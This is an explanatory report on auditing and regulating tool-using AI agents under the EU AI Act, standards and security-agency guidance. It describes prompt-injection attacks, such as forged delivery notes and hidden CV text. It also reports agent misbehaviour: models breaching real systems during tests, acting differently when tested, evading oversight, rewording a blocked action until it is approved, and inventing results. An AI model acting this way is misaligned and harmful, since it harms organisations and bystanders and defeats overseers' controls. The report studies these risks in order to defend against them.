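# Auditing and regulating AI agents that use external tools: standards, regulators' requirements and formal assurance

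## Tool-using agents and what it means to audit one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through external tools with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write code and pay invoices. Auditing an agent means using evidence to assess the agent, or claims about it, against stated criteria. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers disagree about what that evidence should be, who should gather it and how much should be legally required before an agent may act.

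The EU's AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes one as a system that splits a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one, changes things beyond the conversation (such as by sending an email or writing to a database), and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats calling outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Most of the difficulty of auditing agents comes from this use of outside software.

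### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and sends that list to the model with the user's request. The model can then answer with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. Other software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the "model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle.

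An imaginary shop's customer-service agent has three tools: one reads an order, one issues a refund and one sends an email. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message, the shop's own instructions and the descriptions of the three tools.
2. The model returns a tool call: read order 4417. The shop's software looks up the order and sends back what it finds. The customer paid £38, and the kettle arrived three days ago.
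3. The model returns a second call: refund £38 on order 4417. The shop's software passes the instruction to the payment company and reports that the payment went through.
4. The model returns a third call, containing the customer's address and a short confirmation. The shop's software sends the email.
5. The model returns ordinary text telling the customer that the money is on its way. There is no tool call in it, so the loop ends.

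In the whole exchange the model produced four pieces of text. The shop's software moved the money.

The natural place to check a tool call is between the model's request and its execution. The shop can put a policy enforcement point there, which is a program outside the model that allows or blocks each call according to written rules. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the shop's software sees them. The party that runs a tool can stop it and record what it does, while everyone else depends on what that party passes on.

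Developers can also limit what the model fills in, and OpenAI advises them to use code to supply any argument they already know. In its example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the refund tool should take no order number from the model. The agent then cannot refund somebody else's order, whatever text the model produces.

### What changes when a system acts

An agent that wrongly issues a refund costs the shop money that a later apology won't recover, whereas a chatbot that misstates the refund policy only gives a wrong answer. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that once a system has such side effects, "its failures are no longer only content problems". The paper treats them as failures of a whole system, and argues that neither training a model to behave as intended nor testing it before release is enough to deal with them. The effects can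 also reach people who had no part in the task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes models under test that gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The refund agent acts with the shop's credentials, so the payment company receives a valid instruction whether or not the refund was right. Security specialists call this weakness a "confused deputy", because somebody with few privileges can manipulate a trusted program into using its greater ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. An organisation lets an agent handle support tickets, adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing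 its privileges, and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent continues to rely on the old permissions, and the attacker moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The damage results from overly broad permissions, and no step requires a clever attack on the model. In a similar scenario about procurement, the agencies add that the logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity.

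Attackers can also place instructions in the text that an agent reads, which the agent then follows. This is called prompt injection. For example, when ordering the kettle, the customer could have typed into the delivery notes that a manager had approved a £900 refund. The tool that reads the order would return the note along with the price and date, and the model would receive all of it in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions.

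*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that a visitor types into a web page runs as a command in the site's database. Databases treat commands and data differently, so developers could prevent this by writing queries that always handle user text as data. A language model does not distinguish between the two, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that it may never be possible to remove the risk fully, and that designers should plan for the worst case, in which an attacker who can reach the model's input has, in effect, direct access to its tools. At the shop, that attacker could issue any refund that the payment account permits.

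Models have become better at resisting these attacks, though the figures depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which later models have since overtaken. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards). If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the set-ups evidently resist repeated attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. These results don't give the shop a single number to rely on, and its agent accepts unlimited messages from anyone.

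Errors can carry through a long chain of tool calls. If the model gets one digit of the order number wrong at the start, the agent refunds a stranger and then emails the stranger's details to the customer, yet each of the three calls looks well formed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Long chains are also harder to reconstruct. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log omits an earlier attempt to send a different email, which a policy check blocked. The agent then changed the wording and tried again until a person approved. An auditor who sees only the two recorded steps cannot tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or getting around the rule.

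### What an audit examines, and how it differs from a test, a certificate or a proof

An audit needs a specific claim to check, and "our agent is safe" is too vague. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim becomes auditable once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the relevant records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The shop might claim that every refund its agent issued in March complied with version 3 of its refund policy, which forbids refunds above the price paid. To check this, an auditor needs records of what the agent did in March. The agent's configuration is not enough, because a refund tool that accepts any amount shows only that the agent could have broken the policy. If the records omit the refund amounts, the auditor cannot decide the claim, whatever else they contain.

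Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, the ability to determine whether a system complied and who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make that determination. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. The auditor has to find out what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible and whether the evidence deserves trust.

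An audit of a tool-using agent covers much more than the model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes starting with an inventory of the agent's identities, its tools, the reach of its credentials, its memory and the systems it acts on. The auditors would then trace where each record came from, and a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion would sign it. Some audits cover a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the safety and security practices of leading AI developers and sets out levels of assurance for the auditors' conclusions.

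Four other procedures sit close to auditing, and their results justify different statements. The table applies each to the refund agent.

| Procedure | What it examines | What a good result entitles someone to say |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agent's behaviour in chosen trials | In these 500 trial conversations the agent never refunded more than the customer paid. |
| Audit | Configurations, records and practices, against criteria that the parties fixed beforehand | On the evidence examined, every refund in March complied with version 3 of the policy. |
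| Certification | A system or an organisation, against a standard | An outside body states that the provider meets this standard, within the scope of the certificate. |
| Conformity assessment | A product and its documentation, against legal requirements | The product meets the legal requirements that the procedure covers. |
| Formal assurance | A system or part of it, against a specification | Under the stated assumptions, the program that checks refunds can never pass one above the price paid. |

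Most of this vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international standards bodies. In the standard, certification always comes from a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A provider's own statement that its product meets requirements is called a "declaration", and a consultant who works under the provider's control counts as the provider. Even a certificate "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". ISO/IEC also use "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, including testing and certification. Product-safety law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure by which a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements. The table uses this narrower sense.

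Formal assurance is evidence in the form of a machine-checked proof. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists the underlying method, formal verification, alongside audits and certificates, and defines it as establishing "whether a system satisfies some requirements using the formal methods of mathematics". Five hundred clean trials are good evidence about similar conversations, but someone chose those 500, and a conversation with a customer who has a forged delivery note may resemble none of them. A proof covers every case within its specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, but it covers nothing else. For example, a proof about refund amounts doesn't establish whether a customer's kettle was broken.

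### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

Rules for agents differ in how binding they are as well as in content. Logging shows this difference because all three kinds of rule cover it. Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems, a legal category that includes recruitment tools, so that the systems can record events automatically. According to Zhao and colleagues, this requirement becomes legally binding on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I.

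In official guidance, David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Ignoring this advice does not itself break the law, although a court or an insurer may later ask why an organisation did so.

Technical standards are voluntary, even when they sound like law. A draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Zhao and colleagues point out that the capitalised "MUST" is a requirement for software that implements the draft, not a legal duty. A standard can gain legal force when a buyer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it. European standards bodies are drafting standards at the European Commission's request to turn the AI Act's general requirements into detailed specifications.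 Nannini and colleagues note that the Act's requirements are fixed in law, while the draft standards may still change.

### Four approaches

Supporters of existing product-safety law would have an agent's provider assess its risks, document its design and establish conformity before putting it on the market, much as for any other product. Security agencies would limit an agent's authority so that it can do little harm if it is mistaken or manipulated, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners even recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are writing technical documents on evaluation, records and permissions that providers could follow and outside bodies could check against. Advocates of formal methods would require proof that an agent, or at least the program that guards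 its tools, cannot take an action the specification forbids.

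## The case for applying existing product-safety law

The shop's refund agent and an agent that screens job applicants can use the same language model, the same loop of tool calls and much the same surrounding code. A mistake by the refund agent might cost the shop £38, while a mistake by the screening agent can deny a qualified person a job, and that person may never learn why. Supporters of product-safety law conclude that regulators should classify a system by its use and require more evidence from its provider when that use is more dangerous, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

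Lawmakers need not rewrite product-safety law whenever the technology changes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before companies used agents widely, yet its rules on recruitment software apply to an agent just as they do to an older scoring program. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act also belongs to an existing framework behind more than 70 EU laws on goods from toys to pressure vessels. Under that framework, a provider must show that a product meets the requirements before selling it, and national authorities can demand the documentation afterwards. Agent developers have voluntarily published little documentation of this kind. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products, fewer than 20% of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation.

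The Act's definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover an agent. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A refund issued by an agent is one such output. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, confirms that the existing definitions suffice and that the rules for AI systems apply to agents. It also describes the Commission's regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

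### From a list of actions to a risk class

Nannini and colleagues propose a twelve-step compliance procedure for providers of agents. It is based on an inventory of every action the agent can take in the outside world, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. For each tool, the provider checks whether it processes personal data, works with a connected product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The shop's tools handle names, addresses and payments, so the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR) applies, and payments law may also apply to the refund tool.

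A software company might sell employers a recruitment agent with four tools, which read a CV, rank the applicants for a vacancy, book an interview and send an email. The inventory looks similar to the shop's, with personal data throughout and emails to members of the public. The two cases differ at the next step, when the provider classifies the use.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act by either of two routes. The first covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. One example is a clinical agent that counts as a medical device because it suggests diagnoses. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration,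 and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers the recruitment and selection of people. Neither annex covers refunds for retail goods such as kettles.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot escape the high-risk class by having a person approve each decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Nor can it escape by splitting the work between several agents, such as one to extract facts from CVs, one to score them and one to write the rejections, because the Commission would treat the combination as a single system. The draft expressly extends this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through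 linked actions" where those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. An agent that only booked interviews at times a recruiter had chosen might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal data very likely counts as profiling.

The two agents therefore end up with very different duties:

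| | Refund agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read an order, issue a refund, send an email | Read a CV, rank applicants, book an interview, send an email |
| Class under the Act | Not high-risk | High-risk, under Annex III, point 4(a) |
| Main duties under the Act | Tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system | Articles 9 to 15, conformity assessment, registration and monitoring, as well as any transparency duties |
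| Who assesses conformity before use | Nobody | The provider |
| What could change the class | A new tool that assesses whether a customer can have credit | Cutting the agent back to booking interviews |

If the shop lets customers pay in instalments and gives its agent a tool to judge who can afford them, the agent comes under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers creditworthiness, even though the model hasn't changed. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives a similar example of a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The guide advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users.

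### What Articles 9 to 15 require of the recruitment agent

Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's use. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's provider must specify which actions the agent takes alone, which need a person's confirmation and when a case must go to a person. The software company might let its agent book interviews unaided but hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it.

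Article 10 governs the data for training, validation and testing, and requires checks for bias. Agents complicate this because they keep producing new data. If recruiters at one employer tend to turn down older applicants, and the agent learns from their feedback, it may do the same. The provider needs a procedure for deciding when a log of past work has become training data.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 13 requires instructions that allow the employer to interpret the rankings and use them properly. Article 12 requires automatic logging. Nannini and colleagues think the logs should let someone reconstruct which tools the agent called, what data it retrieved and what happened as a result. A provider has to reconcile this logging with the GDPR, which forbids keeping more personal data than is necessary for its purpose.

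Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and intervene, to a degree that fits the risk and the system's autonomy. A weekly review of an agent's work comes too late to stop rejection emails it sent days earlier. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider must build in a way to stop an irreversible action beforehand if the action would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk. They also want the controls outside the model, since it may have learned in training to evade oversight and may do so even when instructed not to.

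Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant might hide white text in a CV instructing the agent to rank this application first and forward all the others to an outside address. The provider could instruct the model to ignore such text, but Nannini and colleagues do not count an instruction as a security control. They would remove the dangerous option from the tool. An email tool that can send only approved templates, and only to the applicant whose file is open, cannot forward anyone's CV. This would prevent the leak but not the false ranking, because the agent needs only its normal access to rank applicants. The provider has to rely on testing and the recruiter's judgement to guard against false rankings.

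### Assessment, registration and monitoring

For nearly all Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control, so no outsider has to examine the recruitment agent before an employer starts using it. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and registers the system in a public EU database.

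Two kinds of system need assessment by an outside body. Annex I products need it because the underlying product law already demands it. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, also need it, unless their providers have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards and choose self-assessment under Article 43. The outside assessors, called notified bodies, must each be designated by a national authority. According to Nannini and colleagues, the authorities had formally designated none under the Act as of early 2026.

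After the sale, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to monitor the system's performance, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents. Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of agents keep dated snapshots of the tool list, the stored memory and the access rules, so that they can compare the agent's current state with the one they assessed. Providers may have to repeat the assessment if the agent changes in a way they did not foresee in the original. Liability law gives them some further reason to comply. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, covers software, and Nannini and colleagues expect courts to treat a breach of the AI Act's requirements as strong evidence that a product was defective.

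Most of these duties have not yet started. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses would have begun. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for reporting serious incidents. Systems on the market before the cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

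The transparency rules for systems that deal directly with people kept their original date, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The shop has therefore had to tell customers about its agent since 2 August 2026, while the maker of the recruitment agent has another year before the heavier duties apply.

### Harmonised standards

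Articles 9 to 15 are short and general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting, are meant to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether each standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The Commission's request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standards, but must then show that they comply with the wording of the Act itself.

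One standard has completed this process. EN 18286:2026 specifies a quality management system, meaning the provider's internal procedures for identifying its obligations, meeting them and monitoring afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference. It is the natural standard to start with because it coordinates the others. But it covers the organisation's procedures, so a company could follow it and still have no agreed test of whether its email tool has too much access.

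The standards that would supply such tests are further behind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) as still under development. The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, matters most for tool access. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that pass the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that enquiry comments on these drafts go into the next version of the standard. The first published version may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already identified. The target for completing the drafts was the last quarter of 2026.

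The delay was one of the reasons for the Omnibus. According to the second recital of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late national arrangements caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties only once standards or similar tools were available, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. If the cybersecurity standard is unfinished in December 2027, the makers of recruitment agents will still have to comply with Article 15, without a presumption of conformity to rely on.

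### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the fullest criticism of the Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the Act assumes a product with clear boundaries, stable risks and clearly separated makers and users, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. Two of the three work at The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI policy, and the article builds on the non-profit's June 2025 report.

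Classification is the most immediate difficulty. A company that sells a general-purpose agent often can't know whether its customers will use it to sort email or job applicants, and it was unclear whether the seller's own description would determine the classification. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if the seller presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose would include those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent reading CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity, but law firms are more worried about how widely the rule would apply. DLA Piper (2026) says it in effect presumes that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and Hogan Lovells calls it "a very significant expansion" that could cover providers and deployers of chatbots and agents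 generally.

This is still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Still, the draft weakens the complaint that nobody can classify a general-purpose agent, because the agent's seller can either exclude high-risk uses consistently in every document or accept the full set of duties.

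The division of responsibility is harder to defend. One recruitment agent may involve three companies: the developer of the language model, the software company that builds the agent and the employer that uses it. The Act gives each different duties. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and under a voluntary code of practice, they should also evaluate their models with tools attached. But they cannot foresee every risk of connecting a model to a particular calendar, mailbox and database. The software company depends on what the developer discloses, which may be only a few general caveats. The employer decides what to connect, yet has the lightest duties of the three. Gardhouse and colleagues find that its only duties for ensuring that the agent performs properly are to monitor it and keep its logs.

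Supporters reply that the Act always makes the agent's provider answerable for the whole agent. The provider's duty to manage risk under Article 9 extends beyond what the model's developer chose to disclose. An employer that turns a general office agent into a recruitment tool becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. To help such employers, the Omnibus amended Article 25(2) to require the original provider to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses.

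That exception could remove much of the rule's effect. A seller that follows the draft guidelines and excludes high-risk uses in every document may, with much the same wording, also free itself from helping a customer who uses the agent for those purposes anyway. The customer would then be fully responsible for an agent that it cannot properly examine. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may address this. There is also a gap around companies that run outside tools, since they are usually neither model developers nor providers of AI systems. Under the Act, the agent's provider is supposed to sign agreements with its suppliers, but Nannini and colleagues note that this cannot happen when an agent finds a new tool while it is working.

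Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Articles 9 and 15 measure the right things. Accuracy presupposes a correct answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single answer is correct. Article 15 also requires robustness, which suits agents better, but it refers mainly to backups and fail-safes for technical faults. Article 9 is broader because it applies throughout the system's life, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information to users. It may therefore exclude harm that emerges from several systems interacting. They cite a study of petrol stations in Germany, where adaptive pricing programs learned to collude and raise margins at customers' expense.

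Nannini and colleagues quote a prediction from The Future Society's 2025 report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", and they partly agree. They expect the drafts to deal with excessive privileges and evasion of oversight, but find nothing adequate on agents that delegate to other agents, build up memory between sessions or discover new tools for themselves.

Defenders of the Act can answer that the law still applies where the standards have gaps. Articles 9 to 15 cover a recruitment agent that delegates to other agents even if no standard mentions delegation, in which case the provider must write and defend its own specification. Nannini and colleagues take this reasoning further, arguing that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways the provider cannot trace does not meet the requirements and cannot lawfully go on sale. Technology-neutral duties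 therefore do cover the difficult cases, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a provider has met them, which is a serious weakness when most providers assess themselves.

All of this concerns agents in the high-risk class, and many agents that can do damage are outside it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Running a vending machine is not an Annex III use, so neither Article 9 nor Article 15 would have applied. The same is true of most agents that pay a company's invoices, and of the models that broke into three organisations' real systems during security tests.

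Other EU laws cover this only in part. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software that companies place on the market, but it may not apply to an agent that customers use only as an online service. It also doesn't require agents to operate without causing harm in normal use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law imposes that requirement in advance on agents that are outside the high-risk class and not part of a physical product. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas. Classifying the shop's refund agent as high-risk would probably require new legislation.

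## The case for limiting an agent's authority: what regulators prefer where the stakes are high

An agent that pays a company's invoices is outside the AI Act's high-risk class, yet one wrong payment could cost more than all the refunds the shop issues in a year. Security agencies would limit such an agent's authority. They assume it will sometimes make a mistake or follow an attacker's instructions, and they ask what damage it could then do. The damage depends on which systems the agent can reach, what it can do there without approval, and whether anyone can undo the result. An organisation can settle all of this itself without understanding why the model behaves as it does.

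The fullest official statement of this approach is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its five counterparts published on 1 May 2026. They start from the weaknesses of current testing: small changes in wording can alter an evaluation's result, most evaluations reproduce only some of the conditions an agent will meet in use, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. The agencies write that such gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If nobody can establish beforehand that an agent will behave as intended, it makes sense to limit the harm it can do.

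### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories, beginning with privilege, because an agent's permissions limit the harm it can cause. Their examples are ordinary, such as a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Design and configuration risks come from how someone assembled the system, as with the support-ticket agent whose organisation checked permissions only at start-up.

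Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended, or follows instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates, because updates need reboots. In another example, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent write to any file so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which makes it another confused deputy, since the insider has no right to delete logs.

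Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. A small flaw in how agents divide work can make them replan and pass tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Accountability risks arise when the cause of a failure is hard to trace. If planning, retrieval and execution agents all contributed to a wrong payment, and each kept its own partial log, the organisation may never find out which one caused the error.

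The categories overlap a good deal. The agencies present the deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but a patching agent does not need permission to delete logs, and removing that permission would have stopped the insider without any improvement in the model. Many of the agencies' recommendations likewise reduce risk by limiting what an agent can do.

### What the six agencies recommend

The first recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process. They evidently don't expect every organisation to limit agents to low-risk tasks, since they explain at length how to control high-impact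 actions and open by observing that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, and the agencies apply it to how long access lasts as well as what it covers. Credentials should expire when the job is finished, and for high-impact actions the system should issue them only at the moment of use. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity so that other systems can tell agents apart, though technical standards for this are still developing. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. If an agent delegates work to another, the delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

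The agencies would restrict agents to a list of approved tools and versions, which the organisation would verify regularly. They also want tool descriptions in a standard, neutral format, because agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and pick persuasively described ones more often. A malicious supplier could therefore get its tool called more often by writing a persuasive description.

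A central "policy decision point" should apply the rules to each request an agent makes and decide whether to permit it. A policy enforcement point then allows or blocks the call. Repeating the check matters because circumstances change during a task. For example, an agent that had good reason to open a customer's file at nine o'clock may no longer have one by noon.

Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of such actions. They say several agents must agree before an action of moderate consequence, and a person must also approve an action of high consequence. Agreement among agents is the weaker safeguard, because copies of the same model that read the same forged invoice may all accept it.

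Organisations should introduce agents in phases, starting with restricted tools or an isolated environment, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw an agent's autonomy. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Operators should be able to interrupt a running task and restore an earlier version of the system afterwards. Restoring the system doesn't reverse a bank transfer or recall an email, so for those actions the organisation depends on controls that apply before the agent acts.

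### The procurement agent, step by step

In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The agencies' recommendations include at least one remedy for each step in this scenario, although the agencies don't pair them up themselves.

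| Step in the scenario | Control that could break the chain | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives broad access to money, email and contracts | Least privilege, with separate agents for reading contracts and preparing payments | The attacker misuses whichever agent they reach |
| The organisation checks permissions only at deployment | A policy decision on every request | A harmful request complies with the rules |
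| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output | Authenticated messages and checks on what agents pass to each other | A genuine message contains a false statement |
| An attacker takes over a minor tool | An approved list of verified tools and versions | The attacker compromises a tool after its last check |
| The attacker inherits the agent's privileges | Isolation of the tool, and credentials that the system issues for one action | The attacker acts while a credential is valid |
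| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval before either action | The approver accepts a plausible request |
| The logs look legitimate | An independent record, and alerts on unusual activity | The alert comes after the payment |

No control in the table is sufficient by itself, and the controls depend on one another. Suppose the organisation's rules let the agent pay any listed supplier up to £5,000 without approval. An attacker uses the agent to replace a listed supplier's bank details with their own, then submits an invoice for £4,800. The payment complies with the rules, so it passes the check on each request, and it is too small to need a person's approval. If the agent can't edit bank details, the £4,800 goes to the real supplier, who can return it.

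The agencies call this arrangement separation of duties, and they suggest separate roles for agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act. In this example it protects the organisation better than the approval threshold or the check on each request, because it removes the combination of powers that makes the fraud profitable. However, somebody in the finance department now has to update bank details by hand, and the organisation gave the agent broad access to avoid that sort of delay.

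### Singapore's framework and the Australian addendum

Singapore published its own guidance on agents a few months before the six agencies did. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the minister launched the framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wrote it and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

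IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). An agent that can deploy software but must follow a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy. Under the framework, an organisation should estimate how severe a failure would be, which depends partly on whether the agent can change data and whether anyone can reverse the change. It should then estimate how likely a failure is, which depends on the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to untrusted material. After applying controls, the organisation decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

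Singapore's IMDA and the six agencies largely agree on the controls. Both want least privilege, approved tools, human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, gradual introduction and tamper-proof logs. IMDA is more explicit that, like Nannini and colleagues, it prefers blocking a tool to merely instructing the model to avoid it. It also adds a useful rule that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This would have stopped the insider who got the patching agent to delete the firewall logs.

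They disagree about which tasks are suitable. Singapore has no general rule that agents should do only low-risk work, and several of the companies in its case studies use them in sensitive areas such as payroll and recruitment. Dayos, a business software company, divided up the work by scoring each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

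- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go entirely to the agent, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as failed connections between systems, go to the agent for diagnosis, but an engineer must approve the repair.
- The remaining 10%, including security changes, stay with people.

Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. IMDA gives no comparable figure for errors in this case or most of the others. Its case studies are good evidence that companies can build these controls, but weak evidence of how much harm the controls prevent.

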